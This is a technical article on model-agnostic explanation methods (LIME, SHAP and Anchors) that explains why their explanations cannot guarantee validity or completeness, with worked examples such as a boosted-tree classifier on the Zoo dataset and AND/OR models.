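# Model-agnostic heuristic explanations and why they cannot guarantee validity or completeness

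## Explaining one prediction from outside the model

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal. A model-agnostic explanation is an account of one such output, produced without looking inside the model. To produce one, an analyst feeds the model altered versions of the input, records the outputs and summarises the pattern. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes LIME and SHAP as the most common explanation methods in practice. Both give each part of the input a score. Anchors, a later method from the team that developed LIME, gives a short if-then rule. All three methods are heuristic, meaning that the explanation may well be right, but no step of the procedure proves that it is.

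Some of the demand for explanations is legal. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes the duties that the European Union's AI Act creates. Under Article 86, an organisation that uses certain high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to support its decisions must give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. These explanations are meant to let people exercise further rights, such as contesting the outcome. Someone who relies on an explanation to contest a refusal needs it to be correct.

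### Classifiers, features and queries

The models discussed here are classifiers, which *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) treats as essentially functions from inputs to a finite number of classes, whether they are decision trees, neural networks or something else. One of its examples takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability that the patient is pregnant, and returns "yes" if that probability is at least 0.90. Each test has two possible results, so there are eight combinations. Darwiche also draws a small decision graph that uses no probabilities but returns the same class for all eight, and he treats the two as the same classifier. Someone who could only submit test results and see the class could not tell them apart.

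In the notation of *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a classifier has features numbered 1 to m, and feature i takes its values from a domain Dᵢ. The feature space is the set of all combinations, F = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ, and the classifier is a function κ from F to the set of classes K. An instance is the input v whose prediction, c = κ(v), somebody wants to explain. A query is one input to the model together with the output it returns.

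Feature spaces are much larger than the training data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Zoo* (1990) is a teaching dataset of 101 animals in seven classes. It describes each animal by fifteen yes/no features (hair, feathers, eggs, milk and so on) and by its number of legs, which can be 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8. The feature space has 2¹⁵ × 6 = 196,608 members. Nearly all of them match no animal in the data, and many match no real animal, such as one with feathers, fins, milk and five legs. A classifier trained on the 101 animals still returns a class for every one of them. Defenders and critics of heuristic explanations disagree over whether an explanation must hold for such inputs.

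### Kinds of explanation

One way around the difficulty is to use a model that people can read. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls this interpretability by design and gives very short decision trees and very sparse linear regressions as the clearest cases. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which analysts train any model and apply an explanation method afterwards.

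Readable models can be less accurate than black boxes, though the gap is sometimes small. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a readable additive model reached 0.900. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The paper treats this gap as a real loss, and as a reason to keep the black box and explain it afterwards. Readable models can also need explaining. Marques-Silva points to evidence that even decision trees can yield explanations with arbitrarily many superfluous conditions.

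Post-hoc explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. For example, an analyst might shuffle the values of one feature among all the animals and measure how much the model's error rises. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why the model classified a particular animal as a reptile. LIME, SHAP and Anchors all produce local explanations.

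They also differ in the form of their results. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which assign a number to each feature. Anchors belongs to what Marques-Silva calls feature selection, where the result is a set of features, or of feature values, that matter for the prediction. Readers naturally take such a set to mean that those values determine the prediction, but the meaning of a list of scores is much less obvious. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would produce a different output. *Methods Overview* groups them with Anchors because both rely on a subset of the features.

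Model-agnostic methods rely only on queries to the model. *Methods Overview* describes their common pattern in four steps: sample data, intervene on it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. To explain how a model classified a snake, an analyst might change "venomous" from yes to no, query the model again to see whether the class changes, repeat this with other features and combinations of features, and then summarise the results.

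Model-based methods use the model's structure or parameters. Some need only part of the model, such as gradient methods, which use a neural network's weights to calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. Exact methods based on logical reasoning need the whole model. The method in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) requires translating the model into constraints that an automated reasoner can process. The reasoner then searches for an input that keeps a chosen set of feature values but receives a different class. If it proves that no such input exists, the chosen values guarantee the prediction.

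A heuristic explanation lacks that proof. It is often correct, but a user who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether it is. Being heuristic is different from being model-agnostic. Gradient methods are usually heuristic even though they use the model's internals, and some recent model-agnostic methods prove their explanations, but only for a recorded sample of the model's behaviour, not for the whole feature space. LIME, SHAP and Anchors are both heuristic and model-agnostic. Ignatiev (2020) conjectures in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* that the possibility of error is intrinsic to such methods.

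### Why people work from the outside

The most popular explanation methods don't look inside the model, even though doing so makes proof possible. The case for these methods predates the current generation of models. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also created LIME, argues for them mainly on the grounds of flexibility. A method that needs only queries works on any model, so engineers can choose the most accurate model available and replace it later without retraining users to read a new kind of explanation. They can also compare two competing models in the same terms.

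In one example, two models classified the sentiment of the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was a neural network on sentence embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. LIME explained both predictions with a bar chart of weights on the words, even though the network's own features were not words. For the neural network, "not" and "bad" both received positive weight, because only the two together produced the positive classification.

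Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged limits to this approach. They accepted that readable models are sometimes as accurate as opaque ones, and that some domains may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, in which case an opaque model may be unacceptable or even illegal.

Since then a more practical reason has grown in importance, because outsiders often lack access to the model's internals. Companies serve many of the most capable language models through an interface that accepts and returns text. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the interfaces of most widely deployed language models expose at best the log-probabilities of some output tokens, and that those of the Claude and GPT-5 families expose none. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no known closed model whose provider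 releases its internal states. Users of such models cannot apply gradient methods or reason logically over the model. Owners also have motives for restricting access. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025) favour logic-based methods, but in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* they list the need for access as a drawback of these methods and add that a model's details may reveal sensitive information.

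Explaining an open model is a poor substitute for querying the closed model itself, because two models can agree on an answer and still depend on different sentences in the prompt to reach it. Chlenski and colleagues tested how well explanations carry over between models, using eleven language models and a set of yes/no reading questions. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far each deletion moved the model's preference between the two answers, which is a simple model-agnostic explanation. For each pair of models, they then computed r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median r² was 0.718 for the models' answers but only 0.451 for the effects of the deletions.

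Rawal and colleagues report that, by default, SHAP needs 500 additional queries to explain a single prediction and LIME needs 5,000. Each query to a commercial language model costs money.

### The animal classifier

One example small enough to check by hand is a model that Ignatiev trained on the Zoo data with XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees. A boosted tree model is a collection of decision trees, with q trees for each class. The score of class j is the sum of the q numbers that the input reaches in that class's trees, and the model predicts the class with the largest score. Real models use many trees with many branches, but this one has a single tree for each of the seven classes. Each tree tests a single feature, so the whole model consists of seven tests and fourteen numbers.

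| Class | Test | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail? | −0.0547288768 | 0.007924526 | yes |
| Bird | feathers? | 0.285283029 | −0.0547288768 | no |
| Bug | six legs? | 0.184210524 | −0.0552432425 | no |
| Fish | fins? | 0.19463414 | −0.0549824126 | no |
| Invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550289042 | 0.108808279 | yes |
| Mammal | milk? | 0.311460674 | −0.0536704734 | no |
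| Reptile | venomous? | 0.028965516 | −0.0444687866 | yes |

The instance is a pit viper. In the data, it lays eggs, breathes, hunts, and has a backbone, a tail and venom. It has no hair, feathers, milk, fins, teeth or legs. It doesn't fly or live in water, and it isn't domestic or cat-sized.

Scoring the snake takes one look-up per row. Six of the seven classes get negative scores: amphibian gets −0.0547 because the snake has a tail, bird −0.0547 because it has no feathers, bug −0.0552 because it has no legs, fish −0.0550 because it has no fins, invertebrate −0.0550 because it has a backbone, and mammal −0.0537 because it produces no milk. Reptile gets 0.0290 because the snake is venomous, and the model returns "reptile".

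Reptile's score is only about 0.083 higher than that of mammal, the runner-up. Converting the scores to probabilities in the usual way (raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total) gives reptile about 15 percent and every other class about 14 percent.

Venom supplies the only positive score, but one query casts doubt on whether it is the reason for the prediction. If we change "venomous" to no and leave everything else alone, reptile's score falls to −0.0445, which is still above mammal's −0.0537, so the model returns "reptile" again. The table shows that when every test comes out against its own class, all seven scores are negative and reptile's is the least negative, so "reptile" is the model's default.

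Anyone with access to the model can also see from the table that nine of the sixteen features, including hair and eggs, appear in no tree and so can never affect the outcome. They can write each row as a pair of constraints, as *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) does. For example, if the animal has a tail, the amphibian tree contributes −0.0547, and if it has none, 0.0079. An automated reasoner can then work out the consequences for all 196,608 inputs without running the model on each. Someone who can only submit animals and see the predicted classes has to infer all of this from the queries they make.

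Suppose that such a person, after a few queries, offers the explanation "reptile, because it is venomous". If this means that the model classifies venomous animals as reptiles, it is false, because adding milk to the same snake's features makes mammal the top class, at 0.3115. The explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the model still classified the snake as a reptile when it had no venom.

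## Methods that score features: LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP each condense many queries into one score per feature. A score can mislead because the analyst made too few queries to estimate it accurately. Rerunning the method with a new random seed exposes this sampling error, and making more queries fixes it. A score can also mislead because it measures something other than what the reader has in mind, which more queries can't correct. Changing a setting, such as the size of the neighborhood around the instance, changes what the score measures.

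### How LIME works

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They reasoned that a simple formula may approximate a model near one instance even if the model is too complicated to summarise as a whole. LIME estimates that formula in five steps.

1. The analyst divides the instance into pieces that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A list of ones, x′, stands for the intact instance.
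2. A program makes N altered copies. Each begins as a list z′ of ones and zeros, where a zero marks a missing piece. The program turns z′ into an input z that the model accepts, for example by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches.
3. It queries the model at each z and records the output f(z), usually the probability of the class to be explained.
4. It gives each copy a weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the instance x. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
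5. It fits a linear formula g(z′) = w·z′ to the recorded outputs, with at most K nonzero coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation.

The whole procedure approximates the solution of one minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of x, G is the family of formulas allowed, and the sum runs over the altered copies. Each squared term is the formula's error at one copy, and the weight πₓ(z) makes errors near x count for more. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In this version it is infinite for formulas with more than K nonzero coefficients and zero for the rest. Trying every set of K pieces would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select the pieces with lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. They then refit the coefficients of the selected pieces by least squares.

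For the pit viper, the pieces are its sixteen feature values, and a zero means the copy has some other value for that feature. The result depends on which output the analyst uses as f. The reptile tree tests only for venom, so if f is the reptile score, "venomous" is the only feature that affects it. If f is the probability of "reptile", all seven tested features affect it, because that probability depends on every class's score.

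With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain a large image network. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that running the model takes most of the time, so the only effective way to speed LIME up is to query the model fewer times, which makes repeated runs less consistent.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. First, the chosen pieces cannot express some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the samples and showing the result to the user. They also thought the method was "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later experiments contradicted this.

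### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Four years after LIME was introduced, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly simplified version of it on linear models, where the correct explanation is known. They proved that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes, but that the constant of proportionality varies from feature to feature. One test used the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the model ignored. LIME correctly gave those eight features coefficients close to zero. It gave x₁ about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared.

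*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studies the default software for tables of numbers. That software divides the range of each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. Because it does this separately for each feature, the copies lose any correlation between features in the data. The entry zⱼ is 1 if the copy's value for feature j falls in the same bin as the instance's value, and 0 otherwise.

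For any bounded model, they proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, provided there is no penalty term. (At the default kernel width, the software's own penalty makes almost no difference.) Their expression for these values simplifies to a difference between two averages:

βⱼ = E_π[ f | zⱼ = 1 ] − E_π[ f | zⱼ = 0 ]

E_π is an average over the altered copies, weighted by closeness to the instance. So βⱼ measures how much higher the output is on average when feature j stays in its bin than when it leaves, while the other features vary too.

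A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a coefficient of zero, and the coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of their coefficients. But the averages cover a wide area, because the default kernel width grows with the square root of the number of features. A copy that falls outside the instance's bin on three quarters of its features, which is typical with four bins, still gets more than half the weight of a copy that matches the instance's bin on every feature. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that a width this large cannot count as local.

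Changing the width can reverse an explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg found this with a kernel regression model trained on wine data, where the sign of one coefficient changed as they varied the width. Two users who chose different widths could therefore disagree about whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

The number of bins also matters. In another experiment, the model was linear in ten features, the data were spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the instance lay near the middle. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but with five they were all close to zero, whatever the model's slopes. With five bins, the instance falls in the central one, where the average value is about 0. The average over the other four bins is also about 0, so the two averages cancel in the formula. With four bins, an instance just above zero falls in the bin from 0 to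 5, where the average is about 2.5, while the other three bins average about −0.8.

Because LIME bins feature values, any two instances that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's outputs for them differ. The fitted formula therefore can't match the model at every instance, and LIME lacks additive completeness, meaning its scores need not add up to the prediction minus a baseline.

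All these effects would remain with unlimited queries. Later papers extended the theory to text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives an exact formula for the large-sample coefficients of words. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports that for smooth models, a superpixel's score resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients add up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the instance. This theory gives no rule for choosing the kernel width, a choice that *Green LIME* (2025) describes as still under discussion.

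### How much repeated runs differ

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured the effect of the random seed alone by holding the model, the instance and every setting fixed. Their first model was a random forest of 500 trees that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements, with about 95 percent accuracy. They ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 samples each time, and recorded the top five features from each run. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs.

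They then compared the lists from 20 runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of five features that share two score 0.25. They repeated the test on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken at each of 24 time points, which LIME treats as 600 features.

| Features kept | Tumour model | Sepsis model, patient 1 | Sepsis model, patient 2 |
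|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The first row is the easiest to read, because two lists of one feature either match or don't. For the tumour model, 61 percent of pairs of runs had the same most important feature, compared with only about a third for the sepsis model.

Zhou and colleagues proposed a version of LIME that adjusts how many samples it draws. Before adding each feature, it tests whether that feature's lead over the runner-up would probably hold in a fresh set of samples. If not, it draws more samples and starts again. With a ceiling of 10,000 samples, the runs on the tumour model agreed completely on the first four features and scored 0.85 on all five. The sepsis model needed a ceiling of 100,000, and its scores then ranged from 0.78 to 1. Drawing that many samples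 would be expensive if the model charged for each query.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found another cause of instability in LIME's explanations of images, which is that the default kernel width of 0.25 gives most samples tiny weights. If an image has 20 superpixels, a typical copy lacks half of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy that lacks a single superpixel has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and only about one random copy in 50,000 is that close to the original. The samples therefore have almost no influence on the fit, and the software's penalty on large coefficients pushes all the scores towards zero. With more than 2,000 samples per run, the lists of the top 20 superpixels from different seeds had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4.

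Their remedy is to sample close to the instance, which makes weights unnecessary. One version, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same coefficients as LIME, and they found it stable with 200 to 400 samples. This stability is less impressive at the default width, where their formula keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶), or about 0.9999999. A few hundred samples would then almost certainly all be copies of the unaltered image, so runs could agree perfectly while containing no information. The comparison with LIME is more meaningful at larger widths, where GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples for the same stability.

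Once LIME has selected its features, it guarantees only that their coefficients are the best linear fit to the weighted samples it drew and that, for tabular data, they converge to a known difference of averages. That fit may still be poor, even at the instance being explained.

### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the model's output among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method of division from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to share a game's winnings among players who would win different amounts in different teams, and SHAP treats the features as the players.

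The calculation first needs a value v(S) for every set of features S. SHAP defines it as the model's average output when the features in S have the instance's values and the remaining features vary. If S is empty, v(S) is simply the model's average output, which serves as the baseline φ₀. If S contains every feature, v(S) is f(x), the output for the instance. With M features in all, the score of feature i is

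φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i joins S. The first is the proportion of all possible orderings of the features in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. In other words, if someone revealed the instance's feature values one at a time in random order, φᵢ would be the average change in the expected output at the moment of revealing i.

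Lundberg and Lee justified the formula by three axioms:

- **Local accuracy.** The scores and the baseline add up to the output: φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M = f(x). This is additive completeness.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the instance gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, its score does not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" shows that the Shapley formula is the only way to assign additive scores that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME also fits an additive formula, so with its usual weights it must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. However, the uniqueness result applies only after someone has chosen how to calculate v(S), the value assigned to a subset S of the features, and the axioms don't determine that choice.

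### AND and OR by hand

Two small models with two binary features show what LIME and SHAP each measure. AND returns 1 only if both features are 1, and OR returns 1 if at least one is. The instance is (1, 1). Both models return 1 for it, but OR would still return 1 if only one of the features were 1.

Suppose LIME samples all four inputs and weights them equally. Each coefficient is then the average output when the feature is 1 minus the average output when it is 0. For AND that is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, and for OR it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The two linear models differ only in the constant term, which is −1/4 for AND and 1/4 for OR. An explanation that lists only feature scores leaves this term out.

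| Input | AND | Linear fit to AND | OR | Linear fit to OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/4 |

Both fits are off by 1/4 at every input, including the instance being explained, and no linear formula has a smaller overall error. Sampling does not cause this error, because LIME used every possible input. LIME does worse on a model that returns 1 when the two features are equal. It gives both features a coefficient of 0, although changing either one changes the output.

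Weighting copies by distance gives AND and OR different coefficients. If each altered feature halves a copy's weight, each feature's coefficient is 2/3 for AND and 1/3 for OR. As the kernel narrows, the coefficients approach 1 for AND and 0 for OR, which is the effect of changing one feature alone. Widening the kernel brings the two models' coefficients closer together.

The average output of AND over the four inputs is 1/4. Fixing one feature at 1 raises the average to 1/2, and fixing both raises it to 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 1/4 if it is fixed first and 1/2 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 3/8. Feature 2 has the same value. For OR, the baseline average is 3/4, and fixing either feature at 1 raises it to 1. Each feature adds 1/4 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 1/8. The baseline and the two Shapley values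 sum to the output, 1, for both AND (1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8) and OR (3/4 + 1/8 + 1/8).

So the Shapley values distinguish the two models, which the unweighted linear fit did not, but only for a reader who knows how the inputs were weighted. If each feature of OR is independently 1 in about 13.4 percent of inputs, instead of half, its baseline falls to 1/4 and its scores rise to 3/8 each, the same values that AND produced.

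### Filling in the missing features

A model usually can't process an input with gaps, so to calculate v(S) the analyst has to fill in the features outside S. One of the two main ways is to draw their values independently of the features in S, for example by copying them from other animals in the data. Keeping the pit viper's lack of legs and copying the rest from a bird then produces a legless animal with feathers. The other way is to draw them conditionally, using only values that are realistic given those in S, for example by copying them from other legless animals.

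The choice changes the scores. For example, a model might return feature 1 on data where the two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. The instance is again (1, 1), and the baseline is 1/2. With independent filling-in, fixing feature 2 does not change the model's average output, so feature 1 gets the whole difference of 1/2 and feature 2 gets 0. With conditional filling-in, fixing feature 2 at 1 means that feature 1 must also be 1, so each feature gets 1/4, even though the model never uses feature 2.

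Independent filling-in therefore suits questions about what the model does with its inputs, but it requires querying the model on animals that don't exist. Conditional filling-in shows what each value reveals about the output, but it gives credit to features that are merely correlated with the ones the model uses. Conditional averages are also harder to estimate, because the analyst must know which values occur together.

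Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP by the conditional average, then proposed to approximate it by assuming that the features are independent. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, call the independent version standard, and according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) it is the default in KernelSHAP, the best-known model-agnostic estimator. When features are strongly correlated, a user who has read only Lundberg and Lee's definition may misinterpret the scores as based on the conditional average.

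### Estimating Shapley values

Sixteen features have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets, and the value of each subset is an average over many inputs. Model-agnostic methods can only sample from these subsets and inputs. The older approach draws random orderings of the features, reveals the instance's values in each order and averages how much each feature changes the output.

KernelSHAP uses regression instead, and is close to LIME in form. It represents a set of features as a list of ones and zeros, calculates v for a sample of such sets, and fits an additive formula by weighted least squares. A set of s features out of M has the weight

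π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of different sets of that size. With sixteen features, a set of one feature or of fifteen has a weight of 1/16, and a set of eight has a weight of about 0.00002. LIME's weights always fall as a copy moves away from the instance. These are symmetrical, so a set that keeps almost nothing of the instance counts as much as one that keeps almost everything. The weights of the empty and the full set are infinite, which in practice means that the formula must match the baseline and the instance's output exactly.

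Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every set of features. For AND, the formula has to start from 1/4 and reach 1, so the two scores must add up to 3/4. The two single-feature sets have equal weights and equal values, so the best fit gives each feature a score of 3/8, which is its Shapley value.

When KernelSHAP samples only some of the sets of features, its result is an estimate. With more samples, the estimate converges to the Shapley values for the chosen way of filling in missing features, but a single run doesn't prove how close it has come. The total doesn't reveal errors either, because KernelSHAP forces its scores to add up to the required total even when individual scores are wrong. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) calculated exact Shapley values for small models from their complete tables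 of inputs and outputs, weighting all inputs equally. He reported that SHAP never really reproduces these values, and concluded that comparisons should focus on the order of the features, since that is what matters to human decision-makers.

Some kinds of model don't require sampling. Boetius and colleagues note that exact SHAP values can be computed efficiently for decision trees and additive models, but that the problem is #P-hard for models in general, which computer scientists consider even harder than NP-hard. The tree methods use the tree's branches and the values at its leaves, so they aren't model-agnostic, although they share a software package and the name SHAP with methods that are.

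The SHAP values for the animal classifier can be calculated by hand. Suppose f is the reptile score and all inputs are weighted equally. The score is 0.0290 with venom and −0.0445 without, so the baseline is their average, −0.0078. Venom gets a value of 0.0367, and every other feature gets exactly zero. These values are exact, but they explain the reptile score, not the predicted class, which stays the same without venom.

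### Disagreement and attempts at improvement

LIME and SHAP would disagree even with unlimited queries, because they calculate different averages. For AND, an equally weighted linear fit gives both inputs a score of 1/2, while the Shapley formula gives both 3/8. Each result is correct by its own definition. On models with many features, the difference can also change which features rank highest.

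In a 2025 study of food security in Madagascar's 23 regions, Ralinirina's group found that the ranking of important features depended on whether they used SHAP or LIME. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) followed up with three models that predict the level of chronic malnutrition from 83 features. The two methods agreed in part, consistently ranking rice production, rainfall anomalies and market prices among the top features.

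They also measured how much an explanation changed when they added a little noise to the instance, on a scale where 1 means no change. For a random forest, exact SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. For a neural network, where SHAP, like LIME, has to rely on sampling, LIME scored higher, at 0.738 against 0.694. The researchers attribute much of SHAP's lead on trees to its exact calculation. The evidence is thin because the dataset has only 253 records and the test used 30 of them. Stable explanations were also sometimes uninformative. On a boosted tree model, SHAP scored 0.978 for stability but gave every feature a score of zero for some instances.

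Most recent attempts to improve LIME change the samples, the formula or both. Shrestha and colleagues draw samples directly from a ball around the instance and replace the single linear formula with a piecewise linear one, whose slope can change where the model's does. They tested this version, HF-LIME, on five datasets with three kinds of model and six kernel widths, comparing each formula's predictions with the model's on 50,000 new samples. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's. For a random forest trained on wine data, at LIME's default width, the error fell from 0.376 to 0.065.

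Better sampling accounts for much of the gain. LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but fits a linear formula, had already reduced LIME's error by 47 percent. The test also favours LEMON and HF-LIME, because the fresh samples came from the same kind of neighbourhood those two methods had trained on. A nonlinear formula is also harder to summarise as one score per feature. HF-LIME has to combine the coefficients of every term that involves a feature, and some of those terms involve other features too.

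*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) uses boosted trees as the local formula to audit explanations of retinal images, although people use LIME to explain boosted trees themselves. The best fit accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in the responses.

Recent work on SHAP has concentrated on estimating the same values with less error. Boetius and colleagues list LeverageSHAP and TreeMSR, both from 2025, among the current estimators for neural networks. They point out that researchers have had little to check such estimators against, because computing exact values takes too much computation for all but toy networks. Most tests therefore use very small networks or other kinds of model, and good results there may not carry over to larger networks. Their own method, which needs access to the network's parameters, calculates proven upper and lower bounds on each Shapley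 value.

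## Anchors: rules that hold for most sampled inputs

LIME doesn't state which other inputs its scores apply to. A reader who learns that the word "not" counted towards a positive prediction for one sentence can't tell whether it will count the same way in the next. LIME's creators, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, raised this problem in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), the same year they published LIME. They argued that even if a linear explanation is accurate near its instance, users don't know how far that area extends or where in it the fit is poor. They proposed using if-then rules instead, which they called anchors. One anchor, for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, was that if the person has no education beyond high school, the model almost always predicts an income of $50,000 or less. Users can see at once whether the rule applies to someone.

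*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) sets out the full method. Its main example is again a sentence containing "not bad". A user who applies LIME's positive weight for "not" to a sentence containing "not good" will expect the wrong prediction. The anchor method gives a separate rule for each case, so "not" with "bad" means a positive prediction and "not" with "good" means a negative one. Ribeiro and colleagues also expected rules to take less effort to use, because users of LIME have to add up weights in their heads.

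### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a set of the instance's own feature values, and an input matches the rule if it has all of them. The analyst also chooses a perturbation distribution D, which is a way of generating altered inputs z. Two numbers then describe the rule:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), with z drawn from D among the inputs that match A

cov(A) = P( z matches A ), with z drawn from D

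Here f returns the predicted class. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule that receive the same prediction as the instance x. Coverage is the share of all generated inputs that match the rule. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The method searches for the anchor with the greatest coverage. A rule that lists every value of x has perfect precision but is useless because it covers only x.

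Both numbers depend on D. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the rule's values and copy the rest from rows of real data. For images, they keep the patches in the rule and superimpose another image on the rest. In the AND model from the previous section, the precision of the rule "feature 1 is 1" for the instance (1, 1) is the probability that feature 2 is also 1. If feature 2 is 1 in 96 percent of the data rows, sampling from those rows makes the rule an anchor, but drawing feature 2 by tossing a coin gives the rule a precision of only 50 percent.

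For text, the 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar words of the same grammatical type. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official software instead replaces words outside the rule with a meaningless placeholder by default, each with probability one half. Users who know only the 2018 paper may therefore misjudge which sentences a text rule's precision is measured on.

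### How the search works

As with Shapley values, there are too many sets of features to try them all, and calculating even one rule's exact precision could take an enormous number of queries. Anchors therefore builds rules one condition at a time and estimates their precision from samples.

1. The search starts from the empty rule, which every input matches.
2. It extends each rule it has kept by one more of the instance's values. For the pit viper, the first round produces sixteen candidates, such as "no hair" and "no legs".
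3. It drops any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far, because further conditions can only lower coverage.
4. It estimates the precision of the remaining candidates and keeps the B most precise.
5. It samples each of these until it is confident that the rule's precision lies above or below τ. Rules above τ are anchors, and the search remembers the one with the greatest coverage.
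6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until no candidates remain.

This is a beam search because it keeps several rules in each round. A greedy version keeps only one rule and stops at the first anchor it finds, so it can't undo a bad choice.

The number of queries in step 4 varies by candidate, because a fixed number would waste queries on clearly poor candidates and be too small to separate close ones. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machine in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. Each pull draws one input that matches the rule and queries the model, and the reward is 1 if the prediction is the same as the instance's.

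An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision. To pick a single candidate, it repeatedly samples two: the one with the highest average so far and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than ε above the first's lower bound, and picks the first. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's precision is within ε of the best candidate's. The beam search uses a version that picks B candidates.

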